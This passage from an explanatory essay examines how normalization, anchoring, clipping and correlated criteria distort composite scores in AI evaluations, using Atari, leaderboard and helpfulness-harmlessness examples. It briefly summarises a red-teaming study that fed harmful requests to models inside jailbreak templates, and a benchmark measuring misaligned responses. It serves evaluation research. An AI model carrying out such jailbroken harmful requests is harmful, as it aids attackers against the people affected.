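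The four-model example would also fail this test. With only two models, min-max gives 1 to the better and 0 to the worse on each criterion, however close they are. The composite then works like a vote, following Munda and Nardo's Condorcet rule, whereas with many models it works more like a sum. Under that rule, every pair except A and B ties at equal weights, so the order B, C, D, A can't be rebuilt from the pairs.

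According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some type of rank reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria method, and specialists still dispute its implications. Mazurek and Calvo report that Saaty and Vargas defended rank reversal, arguing that a change in the options may legitimately change the decision. Cabral and colleagues describe a related "constructivist" view, in which the analyst helps people form a judgment and there is no true ranking to discover.

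This is partly right. An evaluator who had seen only the first four models might think a 3-point gap in harmlessness was large, and E shows that gaps can be much larger. But E does not change what happens to the users of B and D. B still safely handles 3 more of every 100 harmful requests than D does, and D is still 20 points more helpful. If seeing E persuades the evaluator that 3 points matter less, the evaluator can change the weights and give that reason. Under min-max, adding E changes the exchange rate between harmlessness and helpfulness by a factor of 13, whether or not the evaluator thinks it should change.

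The reversal came from recalculating the range automatically while leaving the weights at 0.5. Adjusting the weights to the new range, as decision analysts advise for local scales, would have prevented it. Once E joined, harmlessness would need 13 times its former weight relative to helpfulness, or about 0.93 against 0.07. The rate would then stay at 10 and B would stay first.

### When there is no obvious reference

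Relative scaling is easiest to defend when the criteria have no common unit and no natural top or bottom. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build prediction models from tables of data, has this problem. It uses four Kaggle contests. One scores entries by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect separation of two classes. The others use root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of a prediction error, where lower is better and there is no upper limit. Typical errors are around 9 in one contest and around 0.056 in another, so if the raw scores were added, one contest would almost entirely determine the total.

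It is hard to say how large a gain in AUC should offset one unit of error in a forecast of shop visitors. Min-max normalization gives a usable default by treating the gap between the worst and best agents as equal in every contest. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know which agents did well compared with the rest.

The case for normalizing is weaker when scores already share a meaningful unit. Domínguez-Torreiro advises normalizing even then, so that an indicator doesn't get undue influence because it varies more. Nardo and colleagues point to an index whose indicators are all percentages of firms and say that normalizing it would throw away information. The disagreement comes from reading a weight either as a score's influence on the results or as an exchange rate between scores. Equalizing the spreads makes sense if equal weights are meant to give equal influence, but it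 changes an exchange rate that someone chose on purpose. An evaluator who has decided that one more harmful response in 100 matters as much as five more unhelpful ones should not normalize afterwards.

Evaluators can also keep relative scaling but fix its parameters. For indices that appear every year, Nardo and colleagues describe reusing the minimum and maximum, or the mean and standard deviation, from a reference year. Later scores may then exceed 1, which is harmless in a weighted sum. Edalatpanah proves that bounds fixed independently of the options prevent this kind of reversal. However, the reference year's models still determine the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. Avoiding this requires anchors that don't depend on the models, such as chance or human performance.

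### Three AI evaluations

Recent AI reports use both min-max normalization and division by the best score. The two methods differ in which models can affect the others' results.

Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *ENGGPT2*, divide by the best score. They compare a language model from the Italian company Engineering Group with seven others, using this formula for each benchmark:

normalized score = score / (highest score of any model) × 100

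A model's composite is the plain average over the benchmarks for which it has a result. Ciarfaglia and colleagues write that this makes each benchmark contribute equally, but the benchmarks share only the same maximum, and their spreads remain very different. Scores on AIME25, a mathematics competition, run from 0 to 86.7 before scaling and from 0 to 100 after. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, run from 82.3 to 93.9 before scaling and from 87.6 to 100 after. The scaled gap between the best and the worst model is therefore about eight times as large on AIME25, so AIME25 can move the average about eight times as much.

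The other models' composites in this comparison change only when the highest score on a benchmark changes, so removing a weak model doesn't affect them. If Qwen3-30B-A3B were removed, the highest AIME25 score would fall from 86.7 to 83.3, and EngGPT2's normalized score on that benchmark would rise from 69.2 to 72.0. If a new model scored 100, EngGPT2's normalized score would fall to 60. Mazurek and Calvo list scaling by the maximum among the methods that don't depend on the set of options, but this is true only while the highest score stays the same, and in AI it rarely does for long.

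TML-Bench uses min-max. Pinchuk ran ten models on the four contests with time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, five times each, and took the median result. After changing the sign of the errors so that higher is better, the benchmark computes for each contest and time limit

score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

and then averages each model's best score in each contest, with equal weights. Since each time limit has its own scale, a model's best score comes from the limit at which it stood highest relative to the others, which need not be the one where it made its best predictions.

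Pinchuk says that the scores are relative to the observed range. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on which other models are included. In a contest to predict which bank customers will leave, the best median AUC at 1,200 seconds was 0.928, the leading models clustered just above 0.92, and one model reached only 0.813. With that model included, an AUC of 0.920 gives a score of at least 0.93 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the weak models were removed and 0.920 became the lowest AUC, its score would drop to 0. In another contest, most of the models finished within a few ten-thousandths of each other. Without a much weaker model to widen the range, min-max would spread those tiny differences, including noise, over the whole scale.

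The scale can also change when the list of models stays the same. In one contest at 600 seconds, a model had a median error of 10.2, but the middle half of its runs ranged from 9.1 to 13.4. Another five runs could give a quite different median. If that model sets the bottom of the scale, every other model's score changes when its median does.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the same min-max formula to each benchmark, with the minimum and maximum taken over all the models it evaluated. It then computes

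capability score = 0.5 × (average over general benchmarks) + 0.5 × (average over benchmarks specific to the risk)

The general benchmarks cover skills such as coding, mathematics and following instructions, and the specific ones cover knowledge relevant to a risk such as cyberattacks. If there are no specific benchmarks, the score is just the general average. The score measures capability, not safety, but a composite of safety scores would behave the same way.

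The benchmarks within each group have equal weights. In the published scores, the models range from 73.0 to 92.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 6.7 to 86.7 on AIME 2024, another edition of the mathematics competition. One raw point on IFEval therefore counts as much as 4.2 raw points on AIME 2024.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has the lowest score in the set, alone or tied, on 10 of the 11 general benchmarks with published results. Removing it would raise the minimum on 8 of them. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the range would shrink from 45.2 points to 31.6, which would make each point count 43% more. The ranges on IFEval and AIME would not change.

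This is enough to reverse the order of two much stronger models. On the 11 general benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B averages 0.473 and Llama 3.1 405B averages 0.472. Without the small model, their averages become 0.398 and 0.401, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B has its largest normalized lead on IFEval, where the weight per point stays the same. Llama 3.1 405B is ahead on tests of coding, science and general knowledge, where each point now counts between 21% and 26% more. These margins are too small to be a basis for choosing between the two models, but a published ranking would still put one of them first, and which one would depend on whether the list included a third, far weaker model.

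## Anchoring scores to chance and human baselines

To stop weak models from changing the order of strong ones, an evaluator can use *fixed anchors*, reference scores chosen independently of the models compared. Two common choices are the score that guessing would produce and the score of a human expert. With a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U*, the rescaled score is

*x*′ = (*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

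Anchoring uses the min-max formula with a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U* in place of the lowest and highest scores in the comparison set. A model at the lower anchor gets 0 and a model at the upper anchor gets 1, regardless of which other models are compared. Dividing by *U* − *L* still changes the effective weights. With weight *w*, one raw point adds *w*/(*U* − *L*) to the composite, so each point counts more when the anchors are closer together.

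### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test with *n* options, blind guessing gets 1/*n* of the answers right on average. Evaluators who correct for chance use that as the lower anchor and a perfect score as the upper one.

| Options per question | Score from guessing | A raw 40% becomes | Each raw point counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −20% | 2 times |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 1.33 times |
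| 10 | 10% | 33% | 1.11 times |
| Open-ended | 0% | 40% | once |

The rescaled score recovers the share of answers a model knows, assuming the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. For example, a model that knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will get a raw score of about 20 + 80/4 = 40%, which rescales to 20%. Learning one more answer raises the expected raw score by only three quarters of a question, because the model already had a one-in-four chance of getting it right, and the factor of 1.33 makes up for that. But a model that can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, gets a raw score of about 50% and a rescaled score of 33% without being sure of any answer.

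In an equal-weight average of chance-adjusted scores from a two-option test and an open-ended one, a gain of one raw point on the first offsets a loss of two raw points on the second. That rate is sensible if the evaluator wants to count how many questions the model knows the answers to, but it doesn't account for whether knowing the answers on the first test is as valuable as knowing them on the second.

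### Atari games

Researchers who trained programs to play video games used fixed anchors well before anyone ranked chatbots. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tested learning algorithms on Atari 2600 games, each with its own scoring scale. One proposed way to make the scores comparable was to divide each by the score of an agent that moved at random. This failed on Freeway, where random play scores almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands. Another was min-max scaling over the competing algorithms, which gave the best one a perfect 1.0 on Venture even though it played far worse than a person. *The Arcade Learning Environment* also discusses using human scores, but notes that people often play without trying to maximize their score and bring knowledge that a program lacks.

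In 2015 Mnih and colleagues reported the average scores of random play and of a professional human tester on each game, and researchers began rescaling each game's scores so that these two averages became 0 and 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the same numbers. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the tester 12.1, a gap of 12 points. In Alien, the scores are 227.8 and 7,127.7, a gap of 6,900 points. One point in Boxing thus counts as much as 575 points in Alien in any average of human-normalized scores, and that ratio depends on how well the tester happened to play the two games.

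### Which humans

The tester was far from the best player in the world. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) converted the world records for 58 games to the usual human scale and found a median of 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading learning algorithm at the time, had a median of about 200%. They argue that calling such agents superhuman is misleading, and propose using the world record as the upper anchor instead.

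Changing the anchor changes the relative value of points in different games as well as the headline score. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists records of 100 for Boxing and 251,916 for Alien, so on the record scale a Boxing point is worth about 2,500 Alien points, more than four times the earlier rate.

The choice of human baseline can reverse a ranking. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) compares two algorithms, Rainbow and IQN, over 55 games. Rainbow has the higher mean normalized score when the upper anchor is a professional tester (9.12 against 8.85), but the lower one when it is the human world record (0.17 against 0.21), even though the agents' raw scores are the same. This is partly because the tester did badly at a few games, including James Bond and Video Pinball. The small gap between random and human play in those games gives them extra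 weight in every later comparison that uses the tester's scores.

The human and the agent also need the same test conditions. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit for agents because people set the world records over several hours of play, while researchers usually stopped agents after 30 minutes. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* uses the records as its upper anchor but keeps the limit, which probably puts the anchor out of reach in some games however well the agent plays.

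Tests of language models have the same problem. The questions in GPQA, a science test, are meant to be hard for laypeople but relatively easy for specialists. A layperson's score would be much closer to chance than a specialist's, so using the layperson's score as the upper anchor would make each GPQA point count for much more.

### Scores above the upper anchor

An agent that beats the human baseline gets a score above 1, and the evaluator has to decide whether the excess should count. The maximum score varies widely between games. According to *Agent57* (2020), random play scores −17,098 in Skiing, the human −4,337, and the best possible run −3,272, so a perfect run gets a normalized score of 1.08. In Breakout, the human scored 30.5 and the world record is 864, which normalizes to about 30. When the normalized scores are averaged, about 31 extra points in Breakout offset the entire difference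 between random and perfect play in Skiing.

The usual remedy is to clip the scores. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defines a capped human-normalized score, which replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. Among the agents compared in *Agent57*, DeepMind's MuZero has the highest mean and median without the cap but the lowest mean with it, 89.9%. With the cap, its very high scores on many games no longer offset its scores on the few games where it falls short of the human baseline.

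Clipping gives every point beyond the cap a weight of zero. Someone combining helpfulness with harmlessness may want this, because it prevents superhuman helpfulness from making up for extra harm. But it also discards real differences between scores above the cap. Agent57 has a capped mean of 100%, so no later agent can improve on it by this measure. A higher cap, such as the world record, leaves more room for improvement but still discards differences above it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* recommends clipping at the record for a different reason, to stop a few games with extreme scores from dominating the average. Clipping there still has a large effect, cutting MuZero's average from 66% to 34% in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*.

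MLS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that *JANUS* (2026) uses, puts the worst baseline method at 0 and the best at 0.5, which leaves the upper half of the scale for agents that do better. Where a metric has no upper limit, an S-shaped curve gives further gains less and less weight, but never zero. Atari researchers have mostly kept the human scale and changed how they average the scores. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports the interquartile mean alongside the ordinary mean and the median. The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so an agent's few extremely good or bad games matter less.

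### The Open LLM Leaderboard and scores below chance

Human baselines can also determine which tests a composite includes. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which language models had not originally outperformed people, drawn from a larger collection of language tasks called BIG-bench. Excluding the tasks where models were already ahead effectively gave those tasks a weight of zero.

BIG-Bench Hard was one of six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the AI company Hugging Face's popular ranking of freely available models. The first version averaged raw scores. In the launch post for the second, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face explained that it would set chance at 0 and the maximum possible score at 100, and acknowledged that this in effect changes each benchmark's weight. Rescaling also changed which tests looked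 hardest. By raw average, they were a mathematics test and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test. After rescaling, they were the mathematics test and GPQA, because most models had scored only a little above chance on GPQA's four-option questions.

The post illustrates the change with two imaginary models. Model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. The normalization formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20, so the averages become 2 for A and −5 for B, and A's lead grows. Hugging Face writes that B comes out ahead after normalization, but this is true only if B's −20 is raised to zero, which gives B an average of 5 to A's 2.

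The leaderboard raised any score below the lower anchor to 0, as its maintainers explained in the forum thread *Raw results to normalized results* (Ilyasch2) when a user asked how to reproduce its figures. They applied this rule to each subtask separately before averaging.

Raising below-chance scores to 0 keeps models from losing rank to bad luck, which is the usual cause of such scores, but it inflates the average for guessers because they keep their good luck. On a two-option test with 100 questions, a guesser's raw score has a standard deviation of 5 points, which rescaling doubles to 10. About half of all guessers score below chance and get 0, while the others keep their gains, so the average guesser gets about 4 points instead of 0. Averaging over many subtasks doesn't remove this bias, because each subtask score has already been clipped. Keeping the negative scores would avoid it,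 but a model could then lose ground on a test where it was only guessing. I think that is the smaller fault when the purpose is to average many tests.

The chance level can itself be a matter of choice. MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, has a subtask about where people would look for objects. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt noticed that its questions have between two and five options, while the leaderboard's documentation gave a lower anchor of 0.5. The maintainers replied that they used 0.2 because they assumed every question had five options. A raw score of 50% normalizes to 37.5% with the 0.2 anchor and to 0% with the 0.5 anchor, and each raw point above the anchor adds 1.25 normalized points with the former and 2 with the latter.

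In March 2025 Hugging Face's burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard had been retired. The company has since moved toward separate rankings. Each benchmark can now host its own leaderboard and collect results from individual model pages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Anyone who wants to combine these results into a single score has to choose the anchors and the weights.

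### Reference models and fixed caps

Some developers anchor scores to other models. The AI company Reflection did this while building Beam, its first open-weight model. On each benchmark, the lower anchor was the score of a model that Reflection wanted to match or beat, and the upper anchor was the score of a stronger model that served as the current target (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection did not clip the normalized scores. It averaged them within categories such as instruction following and safety, then averaged the categories, and used the overall average to compare versions of Beam during development.

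As Beam improved, the team replaced the upper reference with stronger models. Reflection therefore warns that two totals are directly comparable only if they use the same references. As an invented example, suppose the lower reference scores 50 on helpfulness and 90 on safety, and the upper reference scores 80 and 95. The gaps are 30 and 5 points, so with equal weights a safety point is worth 6 helpfulness points. If the team then adopts a better upper reference that scores 85 and 99, the gaps become 35 and 9, and a safety point is worth only 3.9 helpfulness points. A version of the model that is 2 points safer but 10 points less helpful than another would have the higher total with the old upper reference and the lower total with the new one.

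Reference models also need checking on each benchmark. If the two score almost the same on a safety test, the small gap gives that test a very large weight. If the stronger model is less safe, *U* − *L* is negative and the formula rewards unsafe answers. This reversal can't happen when the anchors are chance and a perfect score.

Fixed caps avoid the need for reference models. Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, score models on finding security flaws in software, using different weights for different jobs. Some of the measures have no natural maximum, so they set caps by hand, such as 50 cents per task for cost and 120 seconds for running time. A model gets full marks for taking no time and none for taking 120 seconds or more. Halder and colleagues note that, because the caps are fixed, a model's score stays the same when the group of models changes.

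The caps still affect how much of one measure offsets another. For a head of engineering, SecLens gives precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) a weight of 12 and running time, capped at 120 seconds, a weight of 7. A percentage point of precision adds 0.12 to the score and a second saved adds 7/120, or 0.058, so one point of precision makes up for about 2 seconds. With a cap of 240 seconds, it would make up for about 4. Delay beyond the cap doesn't lower the score, so a model that takes an hour gets the same running-time score as one that takes two minutes.

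SecLens sets the lower anchor of its main detection measure below chance. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 for always wrong to 1 for always right, with 0 for guessing. SecLens adds 1 and divides by 2, so guessing earns half marks. Anchoring at chance instead would give guessing no marks and make every point of the coefficient count twice as much.

### Harmlessness has no obvious chance level

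Guessing gives a natural zero for a test of knowledge because someone who knows nothing does badly. But the usual test of harmlessness uses only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything or produces random text scores 100%. If the evaluator used either model's score as the lower anchor, as the Atari researchers used the score from random play, *L* and *U* would both be 100 and the formula would divide by zero.

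The evaluator must choose another lower anchor for harmlessness, and each option reflects a judgment about what deserves no credit. One option is 0%, the score of a model that helps with every harmful request. An evaluator who considers any model under 90% unfit for release might use 90% instead. The next table applies several lower anchors to the four invented models from the earlier sections. The weights stay at 0.5, the helpfulness anchors at 0 and 100, and the upper anchor for harmlessness at 100.

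| Lower anchor for harmlessness | Helpfulness points per harmlessness point | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | D, C, B, A |
| 50 | 2 | D, C, B, A |
| 90 | 10 | B, C, D, A |
| 95 | 20 | B, C, A, D |

Adding the very unsafe model E reversed the order under min-max, but here it leaves the order of these four models unchanged in every row. The evaluator can still move D from first place to last by raising the lower anchor. With the anchor at 95, D ties with a model that refuses everything, since both have a composite of 0.5. If the evaluator considers that tie absurd, the anchor is too high for these weights.

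Clipping is riskier for harmlessness scores than for scores on a test of knowledge. With a lower anchor of 90 and scores clipped at zero, a model that helps with 11 harmful requests in 100 gets the same harmlessness score as one that helps with all of them. The model with the higher helpfulness score would then rank higher overall, even if it was the one that helped with every harmful request.

Evaluators also have to choose which point on a rating scale counts as 0%. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), which tests simulations of human behavior, uses the ends of each scale as 0% and 100%, so a neutral 0 on a scale from −5 to 5 becomes 50%. The harmlessness scale in *Pragma-VL* runs from −2 to 2, and a blunt refusal of a dangerous request is rated 0, so the same rule would give it 50%. An evaluator who thought that a blunt refusal was the least a model should do could set it at 0% instead, and each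 point on the scale would then add 50 percentage points rather than 25.

Another possibility is to measure each model from its own starting point. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of bad behavior, divides the increase in a base model's rate of misaligned responses by the largest increase possible, which is 1 minus its original rate. Suppose further training raises one model's rate from 20% to 60% and another's from 50% to 60%. The first model scores 0.5 (40/80) and the second 0.2 (10/50). These scores are useful for studying what the training did, but a customer choosing between the finished models would want to know that they now misbehave equally often.

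A chance level exists if the evaluator also sends harmless requests. A model that ignores the content of requests and refuses 70% of them at random correctly refuses 70% of the harmful ones and correctly answers 30% of the harmless ones, for an average of 50%. Any other refusal rate, including 100%, gives the same average. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The average is 85.2%, which becomes about 70% when scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

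This removes the advantage of refusing everything, but the score now measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which is partly helpfulness. Averaging the two rates also treats a percentage point of wrongly refused harmless requests as just as bad as a percentage point of harmful requests that the model helps with, which few people would accept for requests about building weapons.

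An evaluator who knows the acceptable exchange rate between two criteria can produce it with any reasonable anchors by adjusting the weights, as long as no scores are clipped. Suppose one point of harmlessness should make up for five of helpfulness. With anchors of 0 and 100 on both criteria, harmlessness needs a weight of 5/6 and helpfulness 1/6. If harmlessness is instead anchored at 90 and 100, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. Both versions rank all models identically, including any added later. The evaluator still has to choose the exchange rate, because neither chance nor human performance determines it.

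## How correlated criteria are counted more than once

Rescaling changes how widely the scores on each criterion spread but not the correlations between criteria, which also affect how much each one counts. If models that do well on one criterion tend to do well on another, the two move the composite in the same direction and together account for more of its variance than their weights suggest. When both criteria measure the same underlying quality, that quality gets extra influence, which is called *double counting*.

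### Three standardized criteria

Suppose an evaluator converts helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to z-scores, so that each has a variance of 1, and gives each a weight of one third. Helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.9, and harmlessness is uncorrelated with both. The covariance of two z-scored criteria is simply their correlation, and the weights cancel because they are equal. Each criterion therefore contributes its own variance plus its correlations with the other two:

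- Helpfulness: 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9
- Honesty: 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9
- Harmlessness: 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

The total is 4.8, so the variance shares are 39.6%, 39.6% and 20.8%.

One standard deviation on any criterion still makes up for one on any other. But a model that is one standard deviation above the mean on helpfulness will, on average, also be 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on honesty. Another model with average helpfulness and honesty would have to be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on harmlessness to match its combined score.

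If the correlation between helpfulness and honesty were 1, each would account for 40% of the variance and harmlessness for 20%. Helpfulness and honesty would then be the same list of numbers with a combined weight of two thirds. Because variance depends on the square of the weight, that list would contribute four times as much variance as harmlessness. Adding a third copy of the list, with all four weights at one quarter, would raise the ratio to nine to one. The nominal weight of harmlessness would fall only from 33% to 25%, but its share of the variance would halve to 10%.

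Z-scores don't stop correlated criteria from being counted more than once. Paruolo and colleagues point out that standardizing makes up for unequal variances, but that indicators are usually correlated as well. Subtracting a constant from all of a criterion's scores, or dividing them all by a positive number, doesn't change its correlation with another criterion. Min-max normalization and fixed anchors therefore don't change the correlation either, unless the evaluator clips the scores.

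When two standardized criteria have equal weights, each contributes 1 plus their correlation to the composite's variance, so their shares are always equal. With three or more criteria, the shares can differ. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, write that a 2015 chapter by Oswald and colleagues corrected a common mistake by showing that standardizing criteria and adding them up does not generally make them contribute equally. They contribute equally only if each criterion's correlations with the others add up to the same total.

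### The HelpSteer2 goodness formula

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which people rated 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and combined three of the predictions into a "goodness score":

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

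One of their training methods used this score to pick the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. Another used it as the reward, after subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. That normalization came after the criterion scores were added, so it rescaled the total without changing how much each criterion counted.

The next table applies the formula to the human ratings.

| Criterion | Weight | Share of total weight | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Variance share |
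|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.27 | 1 | 39% to 43% |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 42% | 1.27 | 0.943 | 50% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.65 | 0.498 | 7% to 11% |

The variance shares also depend on the correlation between correctness and coherence, and the published statistics give correlations with helpfulness only. Those two correlations limit what the third can be. Correctness tracks helpfulness so closely that its correlation with coherence can't be very different from that of helpfulness. The exact limits are

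0.943 × 0.498 ± √((1 − 0.943²)(1 − 0.498²)) = 0.47 ± 0.29

so the correlation lies between 0.18 and 0.76, which gives coherence between 7% and 11% of the variance.

Several things separate this from coherence's 24% of the nominal weight, and they don't all work in the same direction:

| What the calculation includes | Coherence's share |
|---|---|
| Nominal weights only | 24% |
| Squared weights, with equal spreads and no correlations | 16% |
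| The actual standard deviations | 5% |
| The correlation between helpfulness and correctness | 3% |
| Coherence's own correlations with the other two | 7% to 11% |

Most of the loss in coherence's share comes from the narrow spread of its ratings. The overlap between helpfulness and correctness then cuts that share roughly in half, but coherence's positive correlation with both more than offsets this cut.

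The shares also change with the responses being rated. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used responses from a single, weaker model. Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness there (the square of their correlation, 0.8525), and correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0%. Coherence therefore adds almost nothing to correctness as a predictor, which is possible only if the two correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. With that correlation, the goodness formula would give coherence about 17% of the variance in the earlier ratings. If coherence also added nothing to correctness in HelpSteer2, its share there would be about 9%. Newer models mostly wrote coherent responses, so the same weight on coherence did less to separate the responses.

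These figures describe people's ratings of the whole dataset. In training, the formula was applied to the reward model's predictions, and the best and worst responses were chosen from those to the same prompt, so the shares there could differ.

Wang and colleagues chose the goodness weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rather than weighting each criterion by its importance. When two criteria are as closely correlated as helpfulness and correctness, quite different weights produce nearly the same scores. For example, moving all of helpfulness's weight to correctness would give weights of 0, 1.45 and 0.45, and the new composite would correlate at about 0.99 with the old one on the human ratings. The weights of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.8 for correctness are therefore not evidence that correctness matters more.

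### A safety score that counts successful attacks twice

Double counting also affects composites that multiply scores instead of adding them. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested 12 language models with 400 harmful requests. Each model received the requests first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. Pal combined four measures into a safety score:

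- the attack success rate with templates, the percentage of requests that the model carried out
- the percentage of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer
- the uplift, meaning how many percentage points the templates added to the attack success rate
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

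Pal rescaled each measure with min-max so that the safest of the 12 models scored 100, then took the geometric mean of the four scores. Uplift and attack success rate (ASR) have a correlation of 0.996, and Pal warns that the composite "counts ASR twice" and offers it only as a description of each model's profile.

The correlation is high because the uplift is the success rate with templates minus the success rate without them. The rate with templates varies from 9.4% to 70.8% across the models, while the rate without them varies only from 1.8% to 16.8%, so subtracting it changes little. In a geometric mean, two nearly identical scores act like one score with twice the exponent. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, scores about 49 on attack success, 47 on uplift and 83 on clear replies, and its composite is about 58. Without the uplift, the composite would be about 62.

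A different measure of uplift would overlap less with the attack success rate. Pal also reports how much the templates raise the log odds of a successful attack, and finds that this varies much less between models. Its correlation with the attack success rate, calculated from Pal's table, is 0.81.

### When correlated criteria both matter

The same table contains another very high correlation, 0.95, between the attack success rate and the percentage of unclear replies. Counting both criteria is much easier to defend here. A model that gives garbled replies to harmful requests isn't doing what the attacker asked, but it is unreliable. Small models happen to have both problems, and a customer might well want to know about each.

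A correlation alone can't show whether two criteria measure one thing or two. *A multiple criteria approach for constructing a pandemic impact assessment composite indicator* (Figueira, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) presents an index of the impact of Covid-19 in Portugal that includes the numbers of Covid patients on ordinary wards and in intensive care. The index gives each number a weight of 0.193, although the two had a correlation of 0.967. The team argued that a statistical link does not establish double counting, that measuring severity required both figures, and that the relation between them had changed during the pandemic. A single abstract number would also have been harder for the public to understand.

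Evaluators can check for redundancy by comparing the definitions. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues proposed correctness and coherence as components of helpfulness, and the HelpSteer2 instructions describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". Correctness there includes whether the response does everything the prompt asked for. A response that ignores the request will therefore score badly on both, by definition. (Raters' general impressions may push the two ratings closer together still, which is a separate problem.)

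Criteria with overlapping definitions don't always have correlated scores. Figueira and colleagues note that the transmission rate of Covid-19 and the number of new cases depend on many of the same factors, including the number of infectious people and how often people meet. Yet the correlation between the two was −0.03 in July 2021. Overlapping definitions are a reason to check for correlation, but an evaluator who relied on them alone would have merged two criteria that varied quite differently.

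Decision analysts also test for *preferential independence*, the condition that trade-offs between some criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. Figueira and colleagues tested one member of their own team, who was both an analyst and an expert. They described two periods with different transmission rates but identical figures for deaths and hospital patients, and asked whether the impact was the same. The expert said it was, and gave the same answer after they doubled the figures for deaths and patients. They had no time to test the other experts, so this is weak evidence. Passing the test supports adding up the criteria, but it doesn't rule out double counting, because two copies of the same criterion could also pass.

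A more direct test is to hold one criterion fixed and ask whether a change in the other still matters. More patients on ordinary wards is worse even if the number in intensive care stays the same, and most people would prefer the more honest of two equally helpful models. Adding helpfulness and honesty is therefore not a mistake, even at a correlation of 0.9, because a model that does better on both provides two benefits.

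Pal's uplift fails this test. Suppose two models both carry out 40% of harmful requests with jailbreak templates, but one carries out 5% of the plain requests and the other 20%. Their uplifts are 35 and 20 points, so the second model gets the better composite score even though it is more dangerous without a jailbreak.

Whether correctness in HelpSteer2 should have its own weight alongside helpfulness depends on what the helpfulness rating covers. One example in the instructions asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. "No" gets 4 for both, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness. Helpfulness clearly adds something when correctness is fixed, but it is harder to say what correctness adds when helpfulness is fixed. If helpfulness measures overall quality, then the more correct of two equally helpful responses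 must be worse in some other way, and rewarding its correctness again makes little sense. If helpfulness instead reflects how useful the response seems to a reader who may miss factual errors, correctness deserves its own weight.

Correlated criteria cause a different problem when they serve as evidence for a single conclusion. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model that combines many indicators to estimate whether AI systems are conscious. The model treats indicators of the same feature as independent given that feature, and the paper acknowledges that this may overstate the evidence when several of them have a common cause. It cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy to check it, which gives him no new evidence. But a second benefit is still a benefit even if it usually comes with the first,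 so an evaluator needs to know whether the criteria are evidence for one quality or are each valuable in themselves.

Even when no criteria are redundant, harmlessness accounts for only 20.8% of the variance in the three-criterion example, despite its nominal weight of one third. Publishing the variance shares next to the weights would show this difference without changing the score.

### Dropping, merging or splitting the weight

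If two criteria are redundant, the evaluator can drop one, merge them, or keep both and split a single weight between them. The next table shows how these options and two statistical adjustments affect the three-criterion example. The weights are in the order helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, and the last column gives the number of standard deviations of helpfulness that offset one standard deviation of harmlessness.

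| Method | Weights | Variance shares | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 39.6%, 39.6%, 20.8% | 1 |
| Drop honesty | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 1 |
| Split one weight | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 24.4%, 24.4%, 51.3% | 2 |
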